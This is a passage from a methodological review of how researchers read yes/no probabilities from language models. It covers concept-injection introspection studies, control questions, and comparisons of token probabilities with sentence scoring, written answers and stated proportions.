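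Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 a vaguer question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. Most of the rise therefore can't count as evidence of the kind of detection the study was looking for.

The check with unrelated questions is also weak because Lindsey counted written answers, and a count can miss a rise in the probability of "yes". If an injection raises the log-odds of "yes" for an unrelated question from −12 to −9, the model will still answer "yes" only about once in 8,000 times. If the log-odds start at −4, the same rise of 3 would produce "yes" in more than a quarter of answers.

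Requiring the model to name the concept doesn't fully make up for this, because the vector was still in place while the model wrote its answer. *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the effect in open models, calls this "concept leakage": once a model has written that it detects a thought about something, the vector makes the concept's name a likely next word. Much of the case for detection therefore depends on the "yes".

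### A rise of 3.19 against a rise of 3.22

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) compared the detection question with control questions on Mistral 22B and several smaller models. The rise in "yes" followed the same pattern across layers and injection strengths for both kinds of question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) then measured the effect in detail on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They injected one of ten concepts into the tokens of a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence, and compared the logits of "YES" and "NO".

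Without an injection, the log-odds of "YES" were −3.96, so the model strongly favoured "NO". Hahami and colleagues subtracted this baseline from each reading and counted the model as having detected the injection if the result was above zero. With the strongest injection at the first layer, accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% by chance.

They then made the same injections but asked factual questions whose answer is "no", such as the one about breathing underwater. At the setting that had given 97.3%, the log-odds rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. The match held at other layers too. These are average changes over five strengths:

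| Layer of the injection | Detection question | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 12 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, "yes" changed by almost the same amount on the detection question as on the factual questions. The average difference between the two changes was −0.01, with a spread of 0.03, so the detection question showed no effect beyond the one on the factual questions. The two changes also had a correlation of 0.999, but this is weaker evidence, because the correlation would be just as high if "yes" always rose twice as much on the detection question.

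Converted to a normalised yes-probability, the rise of 3.19 takes the detection question from about 0.02 to about 0.32. A study that reported only those two numbers would seem to have found a large effect of injection on detection. (It's also worth noticing that "NO" was still the more likely answer on average. The 97.3% counts any rise above the baseline, however small.)

### A push towards "yes", or a loss of certainty?

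Hahami and colleagues describe the effect as a general shift towards "yes". But the correct answer to all their factual questions was "no", so the injection may instead have made the model less certain of everything. That would also move a confident "no" towards the middle. The two explanations make different predictions for other questions. In this invented example, one injection adds 3.2 to the log-odds of every question and another shrinks them all to a fifth of their size:

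| Log-odds before | P(yes) before | P(yes) after adding 3.2 | P(yes) after shrinking to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.69 |

At −4, close to where the detection question started, a push toward "yes" and a loss of certainty would both raise the probability of "yes". A question that normally gets a confident "yes" would distinguish them, because a push would raise that probability and a loss of certainty would lower it.

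The table also shows why a control question needs about the same baseline log-odds as the critical question. If both start at −4, they will rise equally under either explanation, so the researcher doesn't need to know which is right. But the push barely changes the probability of a control that starts at −8, and a loss of certainty doesn't change the probability of one that starts at 0. In both cases, the rise in the critical question would wrongly seem genuine. Measuring the rise in log-odds instead of probability solves the problem for the push, but not for the loss of certainty, which raises a question at −8 by 6.4 and a question at −4 by only 3.2.

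### Tasks that a pull towards "yes" can't solve

Llama could still have been sensitive to the injections even though the yes/no question failed. Hahami and colleagues tested this with tasks in which "yes" isn't an answer. In one, the prompt listed ten sentences and the injection altered the activations of only one. The researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and compared the logits of the numbers 1 to 10, since a bias towards "yes" doesn't affect which number comes next.

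With the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength, the model picked the right sentence 88% of the time, where chance was 10%. That gap is far too large to come from picking the best combination. Each sentence was altered in turn, so a preference for a particular number or sentence couldn't explain the result either.

In the other task, the researchers altered both sentences and asked the model which had the stronger injection. They ran each pair twice, swapping the strengths the second time. Accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% for chance, and tended to be higher when the strengths differed more. The model could do both tasks only when the injections were in the early layers. From about layer 11 on, it found the altered sentence no more often than chance.

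Hahami and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 heads in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence. The correct number then emerged gradually over the following layers, while the disturbance faded. An injection in a late layer leaves too few layers for this to happen.

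These results show that the model's answer can depend on where the alteration is, but they don't quite show that the model detects it as an alteration. The altered sentence may simply stand out, and the model might then pick it in answer to any question about the list. To test this, a researcher could keep the injection and ask "Which sentence would make the best opening for a novel?" If the model picks the altered sentence again, the task has the same problem as the yes/no question. A forced choice removes the pull towards "yes", but it still needs its own control questions.

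### Controls at several baselines

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) found that injecting a concept can change the probability of "yes" much less on control questions than on the detection question. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about the injection. They began the model's answer with "The answer is" and read the probability of "yes".

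The result depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. With no extra information, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. If "yes" and "no" hold nearly all the probability, the log-odds rose by roughly 0.4 without the document and 4.4 with it. The larger rise therefore can't be explained by the higher baseline alone, because injection also had a much stronger effect on the log-odds when the document was present.

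The study's 34 control questions had four kinds of baseline. These are the shifts that injection produced with the same description of the experiment, across six versions of the background text:

| Control questions | Example | Usual P(yes) | Shift in P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "no" (16) | Is Australia larger than Asia? | About 0% | Less than 0.2 points |
| Clear "yes" (8) | Is the Earth a planet? | About 100% | Less than 0.2 points |
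| Ambiguous (6) | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | About 50% | At most 8.0 points |
| Confusing (4) | Do snakes have eyelids? | Unreliable | Up to 25.8 points |

The clear "no" questions are weak evidence against a push. If one of them starts at −11 in log-odds, a push of 4.4 takes it to −6.6, which is a rise of less than 0.2 points. The ambiguous questions are the better test. The same push would take a question from 50% to 99%, and they moved by 8 points at most. (This assumes that each question really is near 50%, and that the average doesn't hide some near 0% and others near 100%.)

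If the model had instead become less certain, the probability of "yes" would not change on ambiguous questions but would change a lot on clear ones. Shrinking the log-odds enough to explain the detection result would move a clear "no" from −11 to about −0.9, which is a nearly 30% probability of "yes". So neither simple explanation fits all the controls, although either could have fit the results of a study with only one kind of question.

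The confusing questions are the main reason for doubt. In several conditions, the probability of "yes" changed more on these questions than on the detection question, though not with the document that produced the 39.9%. There are only four confusing questions, so it's hard to say what they have in common. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that injection may interact with the model's uncertainty.

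In another control, random vectors of the same size replaced the concept vectors. They raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. This rules out that any disturbance of that size has the same effect, but meaningful vectors could still push the model toward "yes" in a way that random ones don't.

As a further test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine in shuffled order. The researchers read the answer from a layer just before the end, where the signal was strongest. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17, which a general pull towards "yes" can't produce. But a few answers accounted for much of the success. With the document in the prompt, the model chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where that was the injected concept, but also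 in 43% of all trials.

The document did not have this effect in every model. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model then gave false positives in 97% of the trials without an injection.

### Controls that resemble the critical question

Questions about Australia and snakes have a different baseline from the detection question. They also don't describe an experiment, mention the model's internals or suggest that something strange may have happened. A pull towards "yes" might occur only with prompts that do. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested this using 821 concepts and two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B.

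There was little sign of a general pull toward "yes" on plain factual questions. For most questions that the models normally answered "no", the rate of "yes" stayed at or near 0% under injection. The largest exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered "yes" 22.7% of the time. Within the network, injection mostly made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on these questions.

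Lederman and Mahowald then wrote controls that kept the framing of the experiment, including the statement that half of the trials would be real and half would be controls:

- Whether somebody had injected a thought into another model, whose conversation appeared in the prompt.
- Whether the model now had hands it could feel.
- Whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

At many injection layers, the models reported an injected thought in the other model about as often as in themselves. They had no evidence about the other model, so their reports about themselves at those layers aren't evidence of detection either. At one of its better settings, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent trials and agreed about the cow in 16.3%. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

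At the settings that Lederman and Mahowald chose for closer study, the detection question still got more "yes" answers than any of these controls. They chose those settings partly because reports about the other model were rare there, which would tend to widen the gap between the detection question and the question about the other model. The hands and cow questions are better evidence because they played no part in the choice. Their results suggest that the framing can produce a large part of the "yes" rate, but not all of it.

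Lederman and Mahowald withdrew a stronger conclusion from an earlier version of the paper, that the gap between reports about the model itself and reports about another model was evidence of direct access to internal states. The prompt about the other model was longer because it included a transcript. When they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, its reports of detection also fell in the early layers. In a shorter version of the comparison, reports about another model became much more common, though often still less common than reports about the model itself.

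### Detecting something unusual

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something has happened without knowing what it is. Qwen claimed detection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in 14% at most. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Stopping the injection before the model began its answer hardly changed detection. But for injections in the middle or late layers, the model then mentioned the right concept much less often, which fits concept leakage. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' list of nine concepts shows that information about the concept survives in the network, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model can carry this information without recognising it as an injected thought, a limit that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept.

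If models detect only that something is unusual, they should also react to unusual text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt began with a long passage telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. The model answered with numbers instead of "yes" and "no", and the order of the options was randomised.

With two options, "injection" and "no injection", several models claimed an injection after the obsessive text. Gemma-3-27B did so in 48.5% of these trials, but in only 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. This comparison is a little unfair, since a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi has no better option to choose. The researchers therefore added a third option, manipulation of the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one of their two prompts:

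| What the researchers did | Model chose "nothing" | Model chose "injection" | Model chose "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because, after a real injection, the model was about equally likely to name an injection or the prompt as the cause. Still, "injection" was more than twice as common after a real injection as after the obsessive text. "Prompt manipulation" was also more common after a real injection, though to a lesser degree, when it should have been most common in the last row of the table. The model seems to have detected that injections were more unusual than the text, without being able to identify what had happened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues object that text also changes a model's internal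 states, so a model could have access to those states and still be unable to tell what changed them.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, give the strongest case that detection isn't just a pull towards "yes". They worked mainly with Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. Lindsey is a co-author. If detection depended on how far a vector points in a single "yes" direction, then subtracting concept B's vector from concept A's and subtracting A's from B's would push the model in opposite directions, so at most one could trigger detection. Yet both triggered detection for 23.3% of the pairs of concepts that the model usually detected.

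They then found that features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that promote "no" by default. The base model hardly has this mechanism and doesn't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. Removing the activation direction that produces refusals raised the instruction-tuned model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

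This is good evidence against a single "yes" direction and for a mechanism that responds to disturbances. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism is specific to questions about injection. Macar and colleagues note that many of the later features correspond to text in or just before negative answers to questions. If those features also lower the probability of "yes" on other questions, suppressing them would raise it there too. The absence of false alarms under several prompts doesn't rule this out, for the same reason as in Lindsey's study. A control like Lederman and Mahowald's, with the same injection and framing but a different question, would test for it.

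The studies also disagree about how much the prompt matters. Macar and colleagues found detection fairly stable across several wordings. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 55% accuracy in the same model without a background document and 79% to 94% with one. Even a document about gardening or a passage of Latin filler was enough to raise accuracy. So a single prompt, even with good controls, gives a poor estimate of what a model can detect.

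### Control questions for a story

The same method works for experiments that edit a story instead of using an injection. An edit that forbids Billy to climb on adds a sentence containing a negative word, makes the story sound more like a cautionary tale and mentions Billy one more time. Any of these changes could make "yes" or "no" more likely in general. For each version of the story, the researcher therefore asks each critical question and several control questions after exactly the same text.

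A good control question has an answer that shouldn't depend on the edit, and its log-odds in the unedited story are close to those of the causal question. "Is Suzy on the horse?" meets the first condition but probably not the second. The story says that she is, so the model will give "yes" a probability near 1, which a push toward "yes" could hardly raise. Questions that the story leaves open are usually better. The researcher can write 20 or 30 of them, measure the log-odds of each after the version in which Billy is allowed on, and keep those within about 0.5 of the causal question. The researcher should choose them before measuring log-odds for the other version, because otherwise the choice could produce the result.

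Here are invented log-odds for the causal question and three controls:

| Question | Billy allowed | Billy forbidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Billy cause the horse to break? | −0.4 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| Was Billy heavier than Suzy? | −0.6 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Was the horse made of wood? | −0.2 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Did the broken horse cause the ride to stop? | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

The effect of the rule on the causal judgement is the change in the critical question minus the average change in the controls:

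$$D = \Delta L_{\text{critical}} - \overline{\Delta L}_{\text{control}} = 1.2 - 0.6 = 0.6$$

The probability of "yes" to the causal question rises from 0.40 to 0.69, but about half of that rise would have happened with any question. Without the control questions, the study would have reported an effect about twice as large.

Each control tests a different alternative explanation. The question about wood has nothing to do with Billy, so it detects a general pull toward "yes". The probability of "yes" to the question about his weight would also rise if the model had become more likely to accept any claim about a child who breaks rules. The question about the ride stopping contains the word "cause", so it would detect a pull specific to causal questions. "Did Suzy cause the horse to break?" is a poor control, although it seems an even closer match, because a model that assigns more causal responsibility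 to Billy may reasonably assign less to Suzy. The controls should also be about as long as the critical question, given what happened to Lederman and Mahowald's comparison.

The statistical test has to be on $D$, calculated for each story and then averaged over stories. A significant effect on the critical questions and a nonsignificant one on the controls isn't enough. Suppose the critical questions change by 1.2 and the controls by 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.5. Only the first change is significant, but the difference between them is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the errors are independent. So there is no evidence that the critical questions changed more than the controls.

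A $D$ close to zero doesn't show that the model is insensitive to the rule, just as the yes/no question couldn't show that Llama was insensitive to injections. A choice between names, such as "Who caused the horse to break, Billy or Suzy?", may work better because a pull towards "yes" can't affect the answer. The question should be asked with the names in both orders. It also needs a control, such as "Who is taller, Billy or Suzy?", because the forbidden version mentions Billy an extra time, which might affect the answer.

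## Comparing the reading with other measures of the same model

Besides using control questions, which apply the yes/no format to other topics, a researcher can test the same topic in a different format. They can score whole sentences instead of asking about them, let the model write a full reply, or ask it for a rating or for the share of people who would say yes. If the probability of "yes" measures a judgement about Billy, these other measures should broadly agree with it. They often don't, and what to conclude from a disagreement depends on what the probability was meant to represent.

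### Asking about a sentence, or scoring it

Grammar is a good test case because a model's knowledge of it shows up in two places. The model can answer questions about a sentence, and it also gives the sentence itself a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(S) = \sum_{i} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Linguists apply direct scoring to minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The method doesn't use a question, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

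Hu and Levy compared direct scoring with asking on 345 sentence pairs from one collection and 390 from another. They tested three small Flan-T5 models from Google and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They asked each model whether each sentence was a good sentence of English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Direct scoring nearly always did best. In a small follow-up in Chinese, however, GPT-3.5 picked the better sentence of a pair about 80% of the time when asked and 60% under direct scoring.

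The yes/no question was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it has to get a "Yes" for one sentence and a "No" for the other, while direct scoring only has to rank the two. A model that leans strongly towards "yes" will answer "Yes" to both. When Hu and Levy showed both sentences in one prompt and asked which was better, accuracy rose in every model that had been above chance. Response bias therefore probably explains some of the yes/no question's weaker results.

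Their other main result is that the strength of a preference under direct scoring correlated less with its strength under questioning as the task moved away from next-word prediction. The correlation was strongest for questions like "What word is most likely to come next?" and weaker for questions about whole sentences. Bias doesn't explain this pattern. A question about who caused an accident is even further from next-word prediction.

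*Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, by Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, gave people and models identical instructions in a test of plausibility. One item has two contexts, "Aalok likes Ben" and "Aalok hates Ben", and the target sentence "Aalok and Ben are friends". Under direct scoring, the model passes if it gives the target a higher probability after the first context than after the second. The target is the same both times, so its length and the frequency of its words cancel out. In the prompted versions, the model had to choose the context that made more sense, or rate each combination from 1 to 5.

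| Model | Direct scoring | Prompted choice | Prompted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 72% | 53% | 50% |
| MPT-7B | 79% | 49% | 50% |
| MPT-30B | 82% | 49% | 51% |
| MPT-30B-chat | 83% | 51% | 64% |

Guessing would score 50%. People's choices and ratings agreed on 96% of the items, so the instructions were clear enough for humans.

MPT-7B chose the first context in 346 of 350 questions. Any model would get the same 49% by always answering "1", so the score is no evidence about whether MPT-7B has learned that friends like each other. Correcting for its bias toward the first context might have recovered some of that knowledge, but Ivanova and colleagues report only the final choices.

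### Larger models close the gap

These are all old or small models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether model size matters. They borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology. A toddler may fail a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because the question is confusing or the story is hard to remember, and an easier format can reveal the ability. Similarly, a model asked about a sentence has to interpret the question, retain its assessment and express it as "1" or "2".

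Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their four tasks compared asking the model with direct scoring, and the other two compared writing an answer with choosing between given ones. Asking and writing an answer, the more demanding formats, generally gave worse results. The gap shrank as the models grew, significantly in three of the four tasks. The gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family, which had much less training data. Within one 7-billion-parameter model, direct word prediction was good early in training, while prompted word prediction caught up slowly.

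*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open-weight models on 1,048 minimal pairs, using eight prompts. Models below 70 billion parameters did better under direct scoring, but models of 70 billion or more did better when prompted for a judgement. So the claim in the title of Hu and Levy's paper, that prompting is no substitute for probability measurements, can't be assumed to hold for the accuracy of large current models.

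Nor does high accuracy under both methods make them interchangeable. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two methods made their errors independently. Kappa was only about 0.25. If each method is right on 90 of 100 pairs, independent errors would produce agreement on 82 pairs, and a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to agreement on 86.5. Each method gets ten pairs wrong, but only about three of these are the same pairs, which the two accuracies alone would not show.

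### Does the failure belong to the model or to the question?

These results bear on a dispute in *PNAS*. In 2023 the linguists Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada reported that three language models judged grammar inaccurately, gave unstable answers and leaned towards "yes". They had prompted the models for judgements, as linguists do with people. Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and three colleagues replied the next year. They turned the same materials into minimal pairs, compared sentence probabilities and concluded that models agree with people on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that this method overestimated the models by holding them to a different standard than humans.

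Both sides have a point, because they were defending different claims. To take a person's place in a judgement experiment, a model has to answer the experiment's questions well, and a high score on some other test doesn't show that it can. But a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks a grammatical rule, since it may have the rule and still answer the question badly. A bias towards "yes" makes this evidence even weaker, because it causes errors specifically on the ungrammatical sentences, which can look like ignorance of grammar.

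Roni Katzir, another linguist, raised a more basic objection in 2023. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is how they use it under particular conditions. Tired speakers may lose track of a long sentence even though they know the grammar, and they often recover with more time. Katzir argues that a language model's errors can't be explained this way. Its network computes the same distribution every time for the same text, and extra time doesn't change the result, so its behaviour directly reflects its competence.

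Hu and Levy reply that we can still distinguish competence from performance by measuring competence with the probabilities of sentences and performance with the answers to prompts. They also point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains examples or when they can reason first. Reasoning models have since strengthened this reply, because writing out more steps is a kind of extra time and often helps.

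But part of Katzir's objection still holds. The same network computes a sentence's probability and the probability of "yes" in the same kind of way, and nothing inside it marks one rather than the other as knowledge. Treating the sentence's probability as the model's competence is reasonable for grammar, where the construct is close to "which sentences the model tends to produce", but doing so for any other construct needs a separate argument.

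### Can a model report its own probabilities?

One way to defend a prompted answer would be to show that it reports the model's own probabilities. A model asked whether a sentence is grammatical, for example, might base its answer on the probability it would give that sentence. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's answers with its own sentence probabilities and with those of other models. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of another model, even a nearly identical one. The set included copies of one model trained from different random starting points, which made the comparison very strict.

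They found no such advantage. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. The same was true of a simpler task, choosing the more likely next word, on four sets of 1,000 items. The answers therefore contain information about English, but apparently no privileged information about the model giving them.

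The correlations between answers and sentence probabilities never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar experiment. This somewhat understates how closely the two are related, because Song and colleagues used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, and leaving out pairs that every model gets right tends to lower a correlation. The comparison between a model and its near-copies doesn't have this problem, since it uses the same pairs for both.

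Felix Binder and colleagues had reached a more positive conclusion in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of an answer, and found that each model predicted itself better than another model trained on the same facts did. Song and colleagues, who didn't train their models this way, object that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were. The advantage was also narrow. The models couldn't predict some properties of their longer responses better than a guess based on the most common behaviour, and they had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, such as whether a hint would sway them.

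Researchers have to validate a model's answer to "How likely are you to answer yes?" like any other output, because it may not match the model's probability of "yes".

### The first token and the written answer

For an instruction-tuned model, the most obvious comparison is with the answer it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *My Answer is C*, using multiple-choice questions and six chat models. They took the option letter with the highest probability at the first token, let the model write its reply, and used a trained classifier to identify which option the reply gave. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed up to 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B. For the largest Llama 2 model, 70B, the mismatch rate was as low as 13.3%.

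Refusals caused much of this. Llama 2 7B declined to give an opinion on up to 51.4% of the questions, but a script that compares the probabilities of the letters A to D still picks one. On an exam benchmark, the same model refused every question in a category called "moral scenarios". It failed the category completely when scored by its text, although its first-token probabilities still produced an answer to each question. Someone studying how the model treats its users should count the refusals. Someone studying what it would choose if forced to might prefer the letter probabilities, but the result then describes a choice that the model doesn't make in practice.

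Not all mismatches were refusals. One prompt showed the required format with a dummy question whose answer was "C". With that prompt, the first-token method read about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers as "C", compared with 32.1% when the prompt only asked the model to start with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly over the options.

A second paper by largely the same team, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, concentrated on exam questions, where there is a correct answer:

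| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Gemma's first-token accuracy is barely above the 25% it would get by guessing, though its written answers are correct for half the questions. Most of its replies began by repeating "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Reading the third token instead made the results slightly more robust, but still less robust than those from its written answers.

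Written answers also changed less when the researchers altered the question. Wang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time and 1 if it splits evenly between two answers. When they shuffled the options, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written ones, and Gemma had 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral, where the two methods rarely disagreed, both figures were 0.52. The first paper also found text answers more consistent, but it used opinion questions, on which a model that refuses every time probably looks very consistent, so the exam questions are better evidence.

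For the two models with more than 50% mismatch, the written answers also had less position bias than first-token probabilities did after a specialised correction. A correction can remove bias from the probabilities, but it can't help much if they are read at the wrong place in the reply.

### When the two have to agree

In these experiments, the model wrote its reply by picking the most likely token at each step, so if "Yes" was the most likely first token, the reply started with "Yes". With a yes/no question, the first-token reading could therefore contradict the start of the reply only when some third token was more likely than both "Yes" and "No".

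Suppose that each answer has only one form. The more likely answer then has at least half of the coverage, and no other token can have more than 1 minus the coverage. So one of the two answers must be the most likely token whenever

$$\frac{\text{coverage}}{2} > 1 - \text{coverage}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \text{coverage} > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

When coverage is above two-thirds, a mismatch can come only from a reply that starts with "No" but means yes, or the reverse. The 2024 mismatch rates are largely due to low coverage, and when a study reports its coverage, readers can judge whether the same explanation applies to its results.

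Newer models seem to do well when the prompt asks for one word. In Huang's check on two open-weight models, sampled "yes" and "no" answers closely matched the logits, though this doesn't show that either would match a free-form reply. If a reasoning model is made to answer before it reasons, that answer can still differ from its final one, however much of the probability falls on "yes" and "no".

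Many researchers fix the start of the reply to get round the problem. Song and colleagues, for instance, added "My answer is" after each question. The reading then agrees with what the model writes after that opening, but not necessarily with the reply it would have written on its own. A model that would otherwise have refused to answer now has to choose an answer.

### Asking for the share of people

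If the probability of "yes" is meant to estimate what share of people would say yes, the researcher can also ask the model for that percentage. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, compared several ways of recovering the full spread of human answers. They used 144 short moral scenarios, half of them new, which 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

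In one method, they asked the model for its rating 500 times at a temperature of 1 and treated the ratings as a simulated population. In another, they asked once for the proportion of people who would choose each of the nine ratings. In a third, they asked for the mean and standard deviation and built a bell-shaped distribution from them. They measured the error as the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

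where $p_k$ is the model's share for rating $k$ and $q_k$ is the human share. It gives the fraction of answers that would have to move to another rating for the two distributions to match. With only "yes" and "no", it is simply the distance between the yes-probability and the share of people who say yes.

| Model | Repeated answers | Stated proportions | Stated mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
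| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

GPT-5's error was half as large when it stated the proportions. Doing so reduced Qwen's error only slightly, and Qwen returned usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. GPT-5's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with the average human rating, so repeated answers can rank the scenarios almost correctly and still poorly represent how people disagree.

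This first comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two prompts contained different questions. The repeated prompt was about how ethical the scenario was and didn't mention other people, so a model with a firm view should give the same rating every time. Dillion and colleagues' second dataset avoids this problem. It has 36 questions about family values from a survey in 32 countries, and the repeated prompt instructed the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. For the pooled international answers, GPT-4.1 still had an error of 0.52 with repeated answers, compared with 0.13 with stated proportions. Llama-3.3-70B's errors were 0.55 and 0.24. The survey data came out after both models were trained, so the models can't have memorised it.

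Dillion and colleagues repeatedly sampled the model's answers to the survey, at a temperature of 1, instead of reading token probabilities. Each answer was a single number, and 500 such answers are enough to estimate the underlying probabilities to within a few percentage points. Reading the probabilities directly would therefore probably have given much the same poor match.

If the study is about people, the model's estimate of the proportion who would say "yes" is a good replacement for the yes-probability. It is a poor check on the model's own judgement, because a model could estimate that 70% of people would call Billy the cause and itself answer "no" every time without contradiction.

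A model's stated confidence is also hard to interpret. GPT-5 reported lower confidence in its moral ratings on scenarios where people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44 with the spread of human ratings), but its confidence had almost no relation to how far its rating was from the human average (−0.02). Its confidence seems to have reflected how contested the scenario was, and would not have helped a researcher weed out inaccurate ratings.

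### Asking for several estimates at once

The average of several guesses by one person can be more accurate than a single guess. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests whether this works for models. The prompt asks for five probability estimates and a weight for each, and the researcher takes the weighted average. In one example, a model was asked how likely it is that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked directly, while its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

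Jhang preregistered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and the smallest effect that would matter before collecting the data. These tests covered well-known human biases, including the pull of an irrelevant number and the tendency to think in hindsight that an outcome was predictable. Not all of them compared the two formats. Of 45 tests on five model configurations, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction, and only one effect was clearly larger than the preset minimum. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened, so it should have given a probability of 100%. Asking for five estimates increased its error by about 10 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by about 4 points on the same measure.

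A later preregistered experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. Using the weights to average estimates the model had already given changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. The longer request increased the errors by leading the model to produce different estimates. Any elaborate prompt meant to produce a better number carries the same risk, and the only way to find out whether it makes the errors worse is to compare it with the plain question on items that have known answers.

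### What a disagreement means

When two readouts disagree, the researcher should first check how well each agrees with itself. Two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they measure exactly the same thing. The highest correlation to expect is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, for example the correlation between two wordings of the same question. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the ceiling is 0.55. A correlation of 0.5 between yes-probabilities and ratings would then be close to perfect agreement, and the remedy would be more wordings.

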